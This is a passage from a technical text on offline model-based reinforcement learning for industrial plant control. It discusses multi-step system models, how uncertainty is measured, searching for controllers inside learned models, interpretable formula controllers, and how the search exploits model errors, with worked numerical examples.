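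Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. When the measurements contain the full state, a model fitted one step ahead eventually has the lowest forecast error as data accumulate. If part of the state is missing, separate predictors for each future step can have a much smaller systematic error, but they have many more parameters. For two measurements, three actions and 50 future steps, a one-step model has 10 coefficients and the separate predictors have 15,200. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of data, since each recorded trajectory effectively supplies only one training example for a multi-step predictor. Overshooting is a compromise because it scores the model on long forecasts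 but uses one set of weights for every step.

The network receives the logged future actions, which is a serious weakness when the logs come from a running control loop. A feedback controller chose those actions in response to disturbances that came after the forecast began, so they contain information about the temperatures the network is supposed to predict.

The heated plant from the section on operating logs shows what can happen. The plant follows $y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t + 0.5u_t$ plus a random disturbance, and the controller applies $u_t = -0.8y_t$ plus test moves a tenth the size of the disturbances. With enough data, one-step fitting finds the true model. Now compare it with this false one:

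$$y_{t+1} = -0.625u_t$$

In a long forecast with the logged actions, the standard deviation of the true model's error is about 2.3 times that of the disturbances. For the false model, the ratio is only about 1.0, because it predicts the temperature from the controller's reaction to the temperature. The false model also implies that heating cools the plant. Overshooting would pull the fit towards this model, and a long forecast on held-out data would favour it too. The problem doesn't arise with random actions, because they are not a response to anything.

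### Predicting only what the reward needs

The 2007 network has to predict every measurement it uses, since each prediction becomes an input at the next step. On a plant with hundreds of sensors, it would have to model many subsystems that have no bearing on the reward. Duell, Hans and Udluft (2010), in *The Markov Decision Process Extraction Network*, avoid this by splitting the network at the present moment, $t = 0$:

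$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f_{\text{past}}(s_t, z_t, a_t) & \text{for } t < 0\\ f_{\text{present}}(s_0, a_0) & \text{for } t = 0\\ f_{\text{future}}(s_t, a_t) & \text{for } t > 0\end{cases} \qquad r_t = g(s_t, a_t) \ \text{ for } t \ge 0$$

The past part takes the measurements $z_t$ and actions $a_t$ as input and has no training targets. The future part receives only actions and predicts the rewards $r_t$. All information about the past must pass through $s_0$, which becomes the estimate of the Markov state. The two parts have separate weights because the past part gathers information and the future part simulates the plant.

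A theorem in the paper justifies this by showing that modeling the dynamics that predict all future rewards is enough to estimate a state suitable for reinforcement learning. Information that never affects a reward can't affect which action is best. In practice the forecast must have a finite length, which can be chosen using the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 25 steps ahead keeps only 7% of its weight.

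A model trained on one reward may lack information that a different reward needs. If the network instead predicts the quantities that go into the reward, such as consumption and fatigue, engineers can change the weighting of those quantities later.

Duell and colleagues tested the network on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and hid the pole's angular velocity from it. They trained it on 25,000 transitions with ten past and 25 future steps. A simple table-based method fails to balance the pole from the incomplete measurements, but it learned to do so from the network's four-number state. It did even better with that state than with the four true variables, because the table divides each variable into only eight bins and the network had rescaled the variables to make those bins more useful.

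Long delays make such networks hard to train because the error signal tends to shrink at each step back through the chain, a problem known as *vanishing gradients*. If each step preserved 90% of the signal, only 0.2% would remain after 60 steps. The later paper by Duell and colleagues, presented in 2012, adds shortcut connections that skip several steps at a time. With shortcuts of four steps, the signal could go back 60 steps in 15 jumps, and about 21% would remain.

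They compared the two designs on recalling a sequence of random numbers and on a gas turbine simulation with delayed emissions. The correlations show how well each network's internal state could reproduce the true state:

| Task | Delay | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 60 steps | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Gas turbine simulation | 30 steps | 0.988 | 0.995 |

On the turbine, the shortcuts also reduced the forecast error on validation data from 0.0160 to 0.0058. The network with the better forecasts also had the better state estimate. This matters on a real plant, where engineers can measure forecast errors but not the true state.

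### The 2017 recipe

*Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* applied this kind of network to the benchmark in five steps:

1. Run random actions for 1,000 steps, ten times at each of ten loads, for a total of 100,000 transitions.
2. Use separate networks for consumption and fatigue, and calculate the reward from their predictions with the known formula.
3. Give the consumption network 30 past steps and the fatigue network 10, and have both predict 50 future steps.
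4. Train on 70% of the data, and stop when the error on the other 30% no longer improves.
5. Train eight times, and keep the networks with the lowest validation error.

The 30-step window for consumption is long enough to cover the delayed operational costs and a full 24-step cycle of the best shift strategy.

The study also tested *self-input*, its term for giving each network past values of the variable it predicts. In a long rollout, these values increasingly come from the network's own earlier predictions. With self-input, the error in the consumption forecast rose sharply after a few steps, whereas it stayed almost level without it. Self-input improved the fatigue forecast over all 100 steps of the test. The final design therefore used self-input only for fatigue.

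The benchmark's equations suggest why. Past loads and steerings largely determine consumption, so the network can predict it without past consumption readings. If the network has those readings, it can rely on successive values being similar, which works until the values are its own predictions. For fatigue, past readings are the best available evidence of whether one of the hidden variables has started to grow uncontrollably.

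The result doesn't give a general rule for which variables need self-input. Engineers have to test both versions on long forecasts, since a one-step test would probably favour self-input for consumption as well.

This log came entirely from random actions, which a real plant would rarely allow. According to the study, industrial data may come from a constant default controller. Random actions also avoided the problem with overshooting and feedback, so the study's success doesn't show that the same method would work on an ordinary operating log.

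### How errors grow in a rollout

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the model multiplies any existing error by at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps the error $e_H$ satisfies

$$e_H \le \epsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

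where the last expression applies if $L$ is not 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate for $L$ above 1. With a one-step error of 0.1 degrees, the largest possible errors are:

| Growth factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 degrees | 0.99 degrees |
| 1.0 | 1.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees |
| 1.05 | 1.3 degrees | 21 degrees |
| 1.1 | 1.6 degrees | 116 degrees |

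Prediction errors shrink over time in a stable process but grow in an unstable one. In the BurnSim turbine at fuel 0.8, humming grows 1.6-fold per step, so an error of 0.01 at each step can accumulate to 1.8 after ten steps. The turbine cannot recover once humming reaches about 2.0, so a model that is very accurate over one step can still be wrong about whether the turbine will survive.

These figures assume that all errors are in the same direction. Independent random errors partly cancel, so after 50 steps at $L = 1$ they would typically add up to about 0.7 degrees rather than 5. Systematic errors, such as underestimating the effect of heating, recur at every step and don't cancel.

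The controller also affects the growth factor. In the heated plant, the old controller halves a deviation at every step, so a constant one-step error of 0.1 degrees adds up to at most 0.2 degrees. If a new controller doesn't adjust the heating, deviations shrink by only 10% per step and the accumulated error can reach 1 degree. A rollout that is accurate under the old controller can therefore be much less accurate under a new one, even if the one-step errors stay the same.

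### What held-out data do not test

Engineers usually test a model on part of the log that they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training data, provided they set aside whole runs rather than single rows, which are often nearly identical to their neighbours. But the old controller also chose the actions in the held-out part, so the test only measures how well the model predicts the plant under that controller.

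One of the wrong models that fit the heated plant's original log perfectly well is $y_{t+1} = 0.82y_t + 0.4u_t$. If a new controller adds a constant one unit of heat, the real temperature settles 5 degrees above the setpoint, but the model predicts 2.2 degrees.

A random split also hides changes over time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) used data from more than a decade of experiments on DIII-D, during which engineers upgraded the machine several times. Repeating the commands of an old experiment no longer gives the old result. If a random split puts experiments from every year in both the training and test sets, the test result is weak evidence of how well the model will predict next year's machine. Holding out the most recent period would be a harder and more relevant test, although the held-out data still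 wouldn't contain the new controller's actions.

Live measurements may also differ from the logged ones. Both DIII-D studies trained their models on smooth measurements reconstructed by software after each experiment. The running controller receives noisier estimates, and attempts to train a model directly on these estimates failed. The later study therefore trained another network to convert the smooth values into realistic noisy ones, which it used as the controller's inputs during training. In simulated rotation tests with noisy inputs, the average return improved from −1,032 to −405.

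Testing on a second type of model can expose some errors. Sonker, Hu and colleagues repeated their rotation tests with a transformer, a network that uses earlier steps in a sequence directly instead of carrying a state forward. In the original recurrent model, the controllers that had ten steps of history, their own memory or the elapsed time all scored better than the controller that had only the latest readings. In the transformer, all three scored worse than that controller. The controller that used the model's internal state scored highest in both models. Because both models learned from DIII-D's past experiments, agreement between them is weaker evidence than a test on new data.

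Some benchmarks make the modelling problem easier than it would be on a plant. In Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, a learned model of DIII-D stands in for the real machine and generates the data. The methods that need a system model then train one with the same network design as the model that generated the data. These methods had the lowest average errors on most tasks, but they would not have this match on a real machine, because a real plasma does not follow the equations of a neural network.

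### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the plant is random or because the model lacks data. In *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, Feng (2022) calls the first *aleatoric uncertainty*, which more data from the same conditions would not reduce, and the second *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data from the poorly known region would reduce. The difference matters for control because a penalty on unfamiliar actions should not also penalise familiar actions with noisy results.

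The usual way to separate them is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same log from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Each model predicts a probability distribution. Feng measures the spread of a distribution by its entropy $\mathcal{H}$. With $M$ models, individual predictions $P_m$ and average prediction $\bar{P}$, the split is

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\bar{P})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{H}(P_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{H}(P_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

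so the epistemic part measures how much the models disagree. The same idea works with variances. Suppose three models predict 348, 350 and 352 K, each with a standard deviation of 1 K. The average variance within the models is 1, and the variance between their predictions is 2.7. Three models that all predicted 350 K with a standard deviation of 1.9 K would have the same total variance, but all of it would be aleatoric.

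The DIII-D rotation study trained 25 recurrent networks this way on about 18,000 experiments, or roughly 3.6 million time steps. Training first fitted the average prediction, then fitted the predicted variance with the rest of the network frozen. The 2017 recipe also produced several networks for each variable, but it kept only the best one and discarded any information in the differences between their predictions.

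Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Feng trained five networks on a real industrial data set and moved their inputs further and further from the logged conditions. Disagreement between the networks grew at first, but shrank beyond some distance. Feng suspects that when each network is very uncertain by itself, their wide predictions overlap.

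An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer close to the data. Training often includes a small penalty on large weights. Among the linear models that fit the heated plant's original log equally well, this penalty favours approximately

$$y_{t+1} = 0.30y_t - 0.24u_t$$

and every member of the ensemble would end up near it. They would agree almost perfectly that heating cools the plant. A Bayesian linear model with a broad initial distribution over its coefficients would remain uncertain about the effect of heating, because nothing in the log narrows it down.

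Hidden variables also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to tell apart. If the model's inputs don't show that a fatigue variable has started to run away, the resulting jump looks random. More rows of the same log would not reduce that uncertainty, but a longer input history or an additional sensor might.

### Other kinds of system model

The main alternatives differ in what they need before they are useful and in how they tend to go wrong:

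| System model | What it needs | Typical failure | Can it separate the two uncertainties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recurrent network | A large, varied log | Precise but wrong predictions in unfamiliar conditions | No |
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | The same log and several training runs | All members share an error | Approximately |
| Bayesian network with latent variables | A varied log and an initial distribution over the weights | The approximate calculation understates uncertainty | Yes, if the approximation is good |
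| Gaussian process | Little data, and a suitable kernel | Misleading uncertainty bands, and high cost on large logs | Yes, if its noise assumptions hold |
| Physics simulator | Equations and calibration to the plant | Missing effects or wrong parameters | Not by itself |
| Hybrid of physics and learning | Equations and some plant data | The learned part cannot correct the physics outside the data | Only if the learned part can |
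| Transformer or other world model | Usually a very large log or a simulator | Compounding errors in long rollouts | Only with additions such as an ensemble |

Most probabilistic networks predict a separate bell curve for each measurement. A bell curve is a poor fit for a valve that sometimes sticks, because there are two likely outcomes with a gap between them. Feng's networks instead generate sample outcomes, so they can represent such cases and any correlations between measurements. A Bayesian neural network with latent variables can also represent these. It has a probability distribution over its weights to represent epistemic uncertainty and an extra random input to represent variation in the plant. In 2016, Depeweg, Udluft and others proposed a version for learning controllers.

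Gaussian processes are useful when data are scarce. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from one run of a batch process under a PI controller and improves the model from batch to batch. It deliberately uses little data, because strong test signals and detailed simulators are often unavailable in industry. The method relies on new runs to supply the missing data. Large logs are a problem for standard Gaussian processes, which compare every pair of data points. For the 100,000 transitions of the 2017 recipe, the table of comparisons alone would need about 80 gigabytes.

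A physics simulator can predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried, while a log has no data to support such predictions. Tokamak researchers have successfully used simulators to train controllers for the plasma's shape because they understand the physics well. Temperature and rotation inside the plasma are much harder to simulate. Bao and colleagues write that physics simulators are slow, particularly when a learner tries unusual actions, and can need a lot of calibration for each machine. Hybrid models combine known equations with a learned part. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used one to plan how to shut down the plasma in the Swiss tokamak TCV.

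Errors still compound in newer *world models*, which learn to predict how an environment develops, often from images. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a model that is accurate over short periods can still fail over long ones. The usual remedies are compact internal states, ensembles and short rollouts, which are also used in plant models.

Language models have also been used for plant control, but not necessarily to model the plant. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a small language model writes control actions for a nuclear reactor as numbers. A physics simulator is used both to generate the training data and to evaluate the results, so the approach requires a good existing simulator. The tests covered only single-step manoeuvres in simulation, so errors could not build up over a sequence of actions.

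## Searching for a controller inside the learned model

Once engineers have a system model, they can test a candidate controller $\pi$ without touching the plant. The computer takes a starting situation from the log and runs a rollout of $T$ steps in which the candidate chooses the actions. The candidate's score is its average return over a set $S$ of starting situations:

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_0 \in S}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, \tilde{r}(s_k, \pi(s_k)), \qquad s_{k+1} = \tilde{g}(s_k, \pi(s_k))$$

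Here $\tilde{g}$ is the learned model and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward calculated from its predictions. A bad trial wastes only computing time, and a thousand candidates can start from the same situation, which is impossible on a real plant. Finding a controller is then an optimisation problem. Siemens researchers have tackled it by training a control network with gradients, by planning each action afresh, and by searching for short rules that people can read.

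### Training a control network with gradients

The second stage of the Recurrent Control Neural Network starts from the finished plant model. Schaefer and colleagues froze all its weights ($A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\theta$) and attached a small control network, which chooses the action at the present time $t$ and at every simulated step after it:

$$a_\tau = f\left(F \tanh(E p_\tau + b)\right) \quad \text{for } \tau \ge t$$

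The input $p_\tau$ comes from the plant model. $E$, $F$ and $b$ are the weights to be learned, and $f$ can limit the range of the actions. The action then goes into the frozen model, which predicts the quantities $R$ that determine the reward:

$$s_\tau = \tanh(p_\tau + D a_\tau + \theta), \qquad R_{\tau+1} = G\,h(C s_\tau)$$

$G$ is a fixed matrix that picks out the relevant predictions, and $h$ is an optional scaling function. For steps before $t$, the model still receives the logged actions, so each simulated future starts from a situation that occurred. Training adjusts only the control weights, with $c$ as the reward function:

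$$\sum_t \sum_{\tau > t} c(R_\tau) \;\to\; \max_{E,F,b}$$

Backpropagation passes the gradient of the reward back through the simulated time steps to the control network. This gradient gives the direction to change each weight to increase the reward, and it accounts for the effect of each action on rewards many steps later.

Suppose the heated plant from earlier sections has the controller $u_t = -ky_t$ and starts one degree from the setpoint, and the cost is the sum of the squared deviations over the next two steps. The true model multiplies the deviation by $m = 0.9 - 0.5k$ at each step, so the cost is $m^2 + m^4$. At the old setting of $k = 0.8$, the slope of the cost is −0.75. Training therefore increases $k$ until it reaches 1.8, where the deviation disappears in one step. The rival model that fits the original log equally well has $m = 0.1 + 0.5k$. It gives the same cost at $k = 0.8$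 but a slope of +0.75, so training would decrease $k$, which is the wrong direction.

On the standard mountain car, the trained controller needed 104 decisions, while a simple rule of applying full power in whichever direction the car is already moving needed 125. Prioritised sweeping, the table-based learning method that had collected the training data, needed 144. In the simplified version, the three methods needed 21, 26 and 27 decisions respectively. The controller achieved these results even though Schaefer and colleagues had to convert its continuous outputs into the three actions the car allows.

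Recent studies use the same gradient but often keep updating the model. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) holds the model fixed during each controller update, then refits it after every 64 new simulator steps, which include deliberate exploration. The model therefore needs to be accurate only in the states the current controller visits. A model trained on a fixed log is not corrected when the controller reaches new states.

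*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) also starts with a model trained offline and keeps updating it, with a detailed reservoir simulator standing in for the real site. For batch processes, Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, pre-train the controller offline with guidance from a conventional method that improves its actions from one batch to the next. Their model is linear, with coefficients that change during a batch. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) is closer to the 2007 design because it trains the controller entirely in a fixed learned model, but it controls a soft robot rather than a plant.

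### Planning each action with a particle swarm

Swarm planning works without a control network. Like model predictive control, it makes a new plan at every time step and applies only the first action. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Model Predictive Control in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in those terms, but the model comes from logged data and the search needs no gradients.

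*Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* planned 50 steps ahead. With three steerings, a complete plan contains 150 numbers. Each "particle" is one such plan, and the swarm begins with 100 random ones. After scoring them all in the model, the computer moves each plan $x$ by a velocity $v$:

$$v \leftarrow w v + c_1 r_1 (y - x) + c_2 r_2 (\hat{y} - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

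Here $y$ is the best plan this particle has found and $\hat{y}$ is the best any particle has found. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and differ for each of the 150 entries, while $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Each particle keeps some of its previous motion and is pulled towards $y$ and $\hat{y}$.

With 100 particles, 100 rounds and 50 future steps, choosing one action takes 500,000 model steps. In 2017 this took just under 8 seconds on 96 processors. The rounds have to run in sequence, so adding many more processors would have helped little. Eight seconds would be acceptable in a data centre that adjusts its fans every 30 seconds, but the study describes it as too slow for many industrial applications.

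A trained control network avoids this delay because the search takes place beforehand. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as spreading the computation needed for planning over the training phase. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), on nuclear plant control, lists a computing time of about 348 seconds for its predictive optimiser and trains networks to imitate the optimiser's decisions in simulation. A network can then control the plant alone or give the optimiser a good first guess.

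The run-time search in HOFLON, by Durkin and colleagues, is much smaller because it covers only the next action.

### The 2017 comparison

The same 2017 study compared swarm planning with the recurrent controller and neural fitted Q-iteration. All three used the system model that the study had trained on random actions. The recurrent controller trained on the model, the swarm planned in it, and fitted Q-iteration learned from the log but used the model to choose its best policy. Each method had ten runs, tested at ten loads. The table gives the average reward per step:

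| | Estimated maximum | Swarm planning | Recurrent controller | Fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load 10 | −79.75 | −87.83 | −110.16 | −102.24 |
| Load 40 | −126.56 | −136.43 | −146.64 | −148.84 |
| Load 70 | −168.78 | −192.61 | −183.70 | −194.65 |
| Load 100 | −204.96 | −225.87 | −233.55 | −240.33 |
| Mean of all ten loads | −145.49 | −159.84 | −167.01 | −170.66 |
| Best run | | −159.63 | −162.89 | −162.54 |
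| Worst run | | −160.15 | −172.61 | −173.36 |

The maximum comes from a swarm search on the benchmark itself, with all future random events known in advance. That information is not available to a real controller, so it cannot fully close the gap to the maximum.

Swarm planning was best at eight of the ten loads, and the recurrent controller was best at 60 and 70. Loads from 10 to 40 account for about 92% of the average difference between these two methods. For a plant that mostly runs at medium or high load, the benefit of planning would therefore be much smaller than the average difference.

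The ten recurrent controllers had similar training errors, but their real rewards differed by almost 10 points. The study concludes that this method is quite sensitive to errors in the model. An engineer who trained only one controller might have got the best or the worst, so it makes sense to train several and use the model to help choose between them.

The swarm runs all used the same model and varied only in the random start of the search. Their results differed by only half a point, which shows that the search is reliable. The study did not test how much any method's results would change with a newly trained model.

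Fitted Q-iteration had two disadvantages. It could only lower, hold or raise each steering by a full step, which gives 27 possible actions, and it used only the latest readings, despite the benchmark's delays. Its policies improved for about 30 to 40 rounds and then got worse, so keeping the last policy would have given poor results. Its best run held shift near 70, a reasonable fixed value. The best recurrent controller moved shift in a cycle of the wrong length, and only the swarm found the optimal 24-step cycle.

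### Controllers that engineers can read

A neural controller is hard to check because its behaviour depends on hundreds or thousands of weights. One alternative is to search only among controllers that a person can understand.

*Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016) uses *fuzzy rules*, which can apply partially. Each rule has a centre and a width for every measurement, plus a recommended action. The closer the readings are to the centre, the more that recommendation counts. Each particle is a complete set of rules, and the computer scores it by running those rules in the learned model.

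Two rules with 11 numbers in total were enough for the mountain car. A plot of the rules showed that position had little influence and that the controller mostly pushed in the direction of travel. The controller also stopped backing up earlier than the simple rule, which saves time. But for a plant with 200 sensors, each rule would need 401 numbers, so *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) also uses the search to select the relevant variables.

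*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) searches for formulas instead. Genetic programming starts with random formulas, scores them in the model, and creates new ones by swapping parts between good formulas and slightly changing their constants. It also measures each formula's complexity, adding 1 point for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for each division, and 5 for each "if". An engineer can then choose from the best formulas found at each level of complexity.

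For the Industrial Benchmark, the search used 1,000 formulas, 1,000 generations, 100 starting situations and 100 future steps. That is roughly ten billion model steps, as many as swarm planning needs to choose 20,000 actions, but the search only has to run once.

A neural controller with a complexity of 43,617 scored better than the typical formula in the learned model, but formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed it on the benchmark itself. Hein and colleagues conclude that the neural controller had adapted to the model's errors, which a short formula has less freedom to do. The evidence would be stronger with more than one neural controller, since the recurrent controllers differed so much in the earlier comparison.

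They also tried fitting formulas to the neural controller's actions, but the resulting formulas failed badly on the benchmark. The search minimised the difference between the formula's actions and the neural controller's, without considering how each difference would affect the plant.

The results of the ten independent searches had several features in common. For example, the formula for shift always combined the load with the value of shift two to four steps earlier. An engineer can compare such a pattern with existing knowledge of the plant.

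Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, applied the method to a simulated reactor in Siemens' process control software. The existing PID controller stayed in place, and the learned formula adjusted its setpoint. Since the setpoint had previously been constant, they needed new data and ran 100 batches with one setpoint change in each. After discussion with process experts, they chose a formula of complexity 9. Converted to kelvin, it is

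$$\hat{T}_t = S + (S - T_t) - (T_t - T_{t-30}) - 6.5$$

where $S$ is the intended temperature, $T_t$ the current one, $T_{t-30}$ the one 30 seconds ago, and $\hat{T}_t$ the setpoint sent to the PID controller. The first bracket corrects the present error, and the second reduces the setpoint if the temperature is rising.

The engineer has reason to question the last term, because if the reactor ever settled with the PID controller exactly on its setpoint, the formula would hold it about 3.2 K below the intended temperature. The search scored each candidate over only 100 seconds, which may be why it selected a formula with this offset. In the tests, the temperature kept changing during the batch, and the formula reduced the control deviation by 30–38% at three of the four intended temperatures. At the lowest, 352 K, the improvement was only 0.3%, because the setpoint could not go below that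 value.

The formula took only a few lines in the control system's language, so engineers could read and adjust it there. With a neural controller, they have to investigate its behaviour after training. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for factory compressors by changing the inputs and measuring how the controller's actions respond. Such tests can show which inputs matter, but the complete rule remains hard to inspect. The compressor controller, trained in a simulator set up from factory measurements, used about 4% less energy than the installed control logic.

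### How far ahead to look

The horizon $T$ has to be long enough for the consequences of an action to appear. On the Industrial Benchmark, a five-step horizon would include the lower fatigue from raising gain but none of the extra consumption. The mountain car problem needed a horizon of 300 steps for the same reason.

Engineers also have to decide how much the distant future should count. The 2017 study chose the weight $q$ of the last reward and calculated the discount factor from it:

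$$\gamma = q^{1/(T-1)}$$

With $T = 50$ and $q = 0.25$, this gives $\gamma = 0.972$. The formula search on the same benchmark used a horizon of 100 steps and did not discount rewards.

Even with perfect forecasts, looking ahead past a certain point brings no further benefit. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) calls that point the *effective planning horizon* and distinguishes it from the best horizon under uncertainty.

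In a learned model, a longer horizon can make the controller worse because prediction errors accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that controllers trained with one-step models performed clearly worse as the horizon rose from one step to five.

In models that simulate random events, noise also makes actions harder to compare over longer horizons. Suppose a better action adds 10 points to the total reward, all within ten steps, and random events change the reward independently at each step with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the total is then about 32 points over ten steps and 100 points over 100 steps. Detecting the same benefit over the longer horizon therefore takes ten times as many independent simulated runs.

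More data allow a longer planning horizon. *POMRL* (2022) discusses a bound on the loss from planning in an estimated model. Part of the bound comes from ignoring the distant future, and the rest comes from model errors and shrinks as data accumulate. With little data, a discount factor below the true one can therefore give a better controller. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar trade-off in how tightly to limit the controller's complexity. Limits that were too loose or too tight reduced performance, which fits the success of short formulas on the Industrial Benchmark.

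Many recent methods simulate only a few steps and use a learned action value $Q$ for everything after them:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat{r}_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_{t+H}, \hat{a}_{t+H})$$

Here $H$ is the number of simulated steps, and hats mark simulated values. This limits the accumulated model error but relies heavily on $Q$, which may be far too high for unfamiliar actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10-point error in $Q$ changes the total by 9.5 points when $H = 5$, but by only 1.3 when $H = 200$.

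*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the length of simulated runs vary. The researchers trained 100 models and stopped a run when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the logged data. Runs commonly lasted 64 to 512 steps, whereas methods in this field usually use a small fixed number. On 12 data sets from simulated robots, the average score was 80.1, against 83.6 for the best method that deliberately avoids unfamiliar actions. When the researchers lowered the disagreement threshold so that 10% of the logged data exceeded it, runs stopped much earlier and the score fell to 22.5 because the action values became far too high.

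Plant logs are likely to be harder for this method. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 data sets with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, and logs from a steady controller tend to have both traits. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set by testing the finished controllers in the true simulator, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

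## How the search exploits model errors, and how constraints limit it

A candidate controller can score well in the learned model because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance. A search over many candidates tends to pick overestimated ones, a problem known as *model exploitation*.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose the true returns of 1,000 candidates vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate will typically have a predicted return of about 136 and a true return of about 107. A search through a million candidates would raise the winner's predicted return to about 154, but its true return only to about 111.

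The search still helps in this example, but it can do harm when the model's errors are larger for some candidates than for others, as is normal with a plant log. Suppose 900 of the candidates stay in conditions that the log covers well, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The other 100 lead into unfamiliar conditions, where their true returns average 80 and the errors have a standard deviation of 30. The search will almost always pick one of these 100, with a predicted return of about 156 and a true return of about 82. A random pick from the familiar candidates would have a true return of about 100.

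Feng measured the effect on the Industrial Benchmark with two logs of 300 runs each, one from random actions and the other from a cautious controller that kept velocity and gain in a medium range. Controllers trained with no safeguard in a model learned from the random log averaged −254, about the same as the random actions (−247). With the cautious log they averaged −436, twice as bad as the controller that had produced it (−216).

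Choosing an accurate model doesn't prevent the search from exploiting its errors. In the NeoRL benchmark, Qin and colleagues used the models with the lowest error on separate test data. For one log from a simulated running robot, the resulting controller scored −9, while the old controller scored 6,027. With an added penalty for departing from the old controller, the new one scored 6,060.

### How much a small model error can cost

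Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, show how errors in single predictions add up to an error in the predicted return. Let $V(s)$ be the true value of state $s$ under the new controller. At each step, the model's mistake matters only as far as it changes the expected value of the next state:

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{plant}}[V(s')]$$

The gap between the predicted return $\tilde J(\pi)$ and the true return $J(\pi)$ is exactly $\gamma$ times the discounted sum of $G$ over the states and actions that the new controller visits in the model.

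To turn this into a bound, suppose rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, so that $V$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per step in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the plant assign to any event. Each step then contributes at most $\epsilon\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on average, and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$:

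$$\left|\tilde J(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The largest possible return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the misjudgement can reach a fraction $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of it. With a discount factor of 0.97 and an error of 0.01, that is about a third, because the model has roughly a 1% chance of going wrong at each step over an effective horizon of about 33 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same error allows a misjudgement of 99%, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

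The error $\epsilon$ has to be measured in the conditions the new controller reaches, but the log only contains data from conditions the old controller reached. Suppose the error is 0.001 in logged conditions and 0.2 elsewhere. The 0.2 can't be calculated from the log, and a test on held-out data would give 0.001, which bounds the misjudgement at about 3%. If the new controller spends a tenth of its (discounted) time in unfamiliar conditions, its average error is 0.021, and the bound rises to 68%.

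Total variation also works poorly for some models. If the plant and the model are both deterministic, the distance is 1 whenever their predictions differ, even by a thousandth of a degree. Yu and colleagues give an alternative for when the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state. If each prediction is off by at most $\delta$, the return is off by at most $\gamma L\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For example, if one kelvin changes the value by at most 2 points and each prediction is off by up to 0.1 K, the return is off by at most about 6.5 points at a discount factor of 0.97. Yu and colleagues generally prefer total variation because engineers usually can't verify $L$.

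### Penalising uncertain predictions

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

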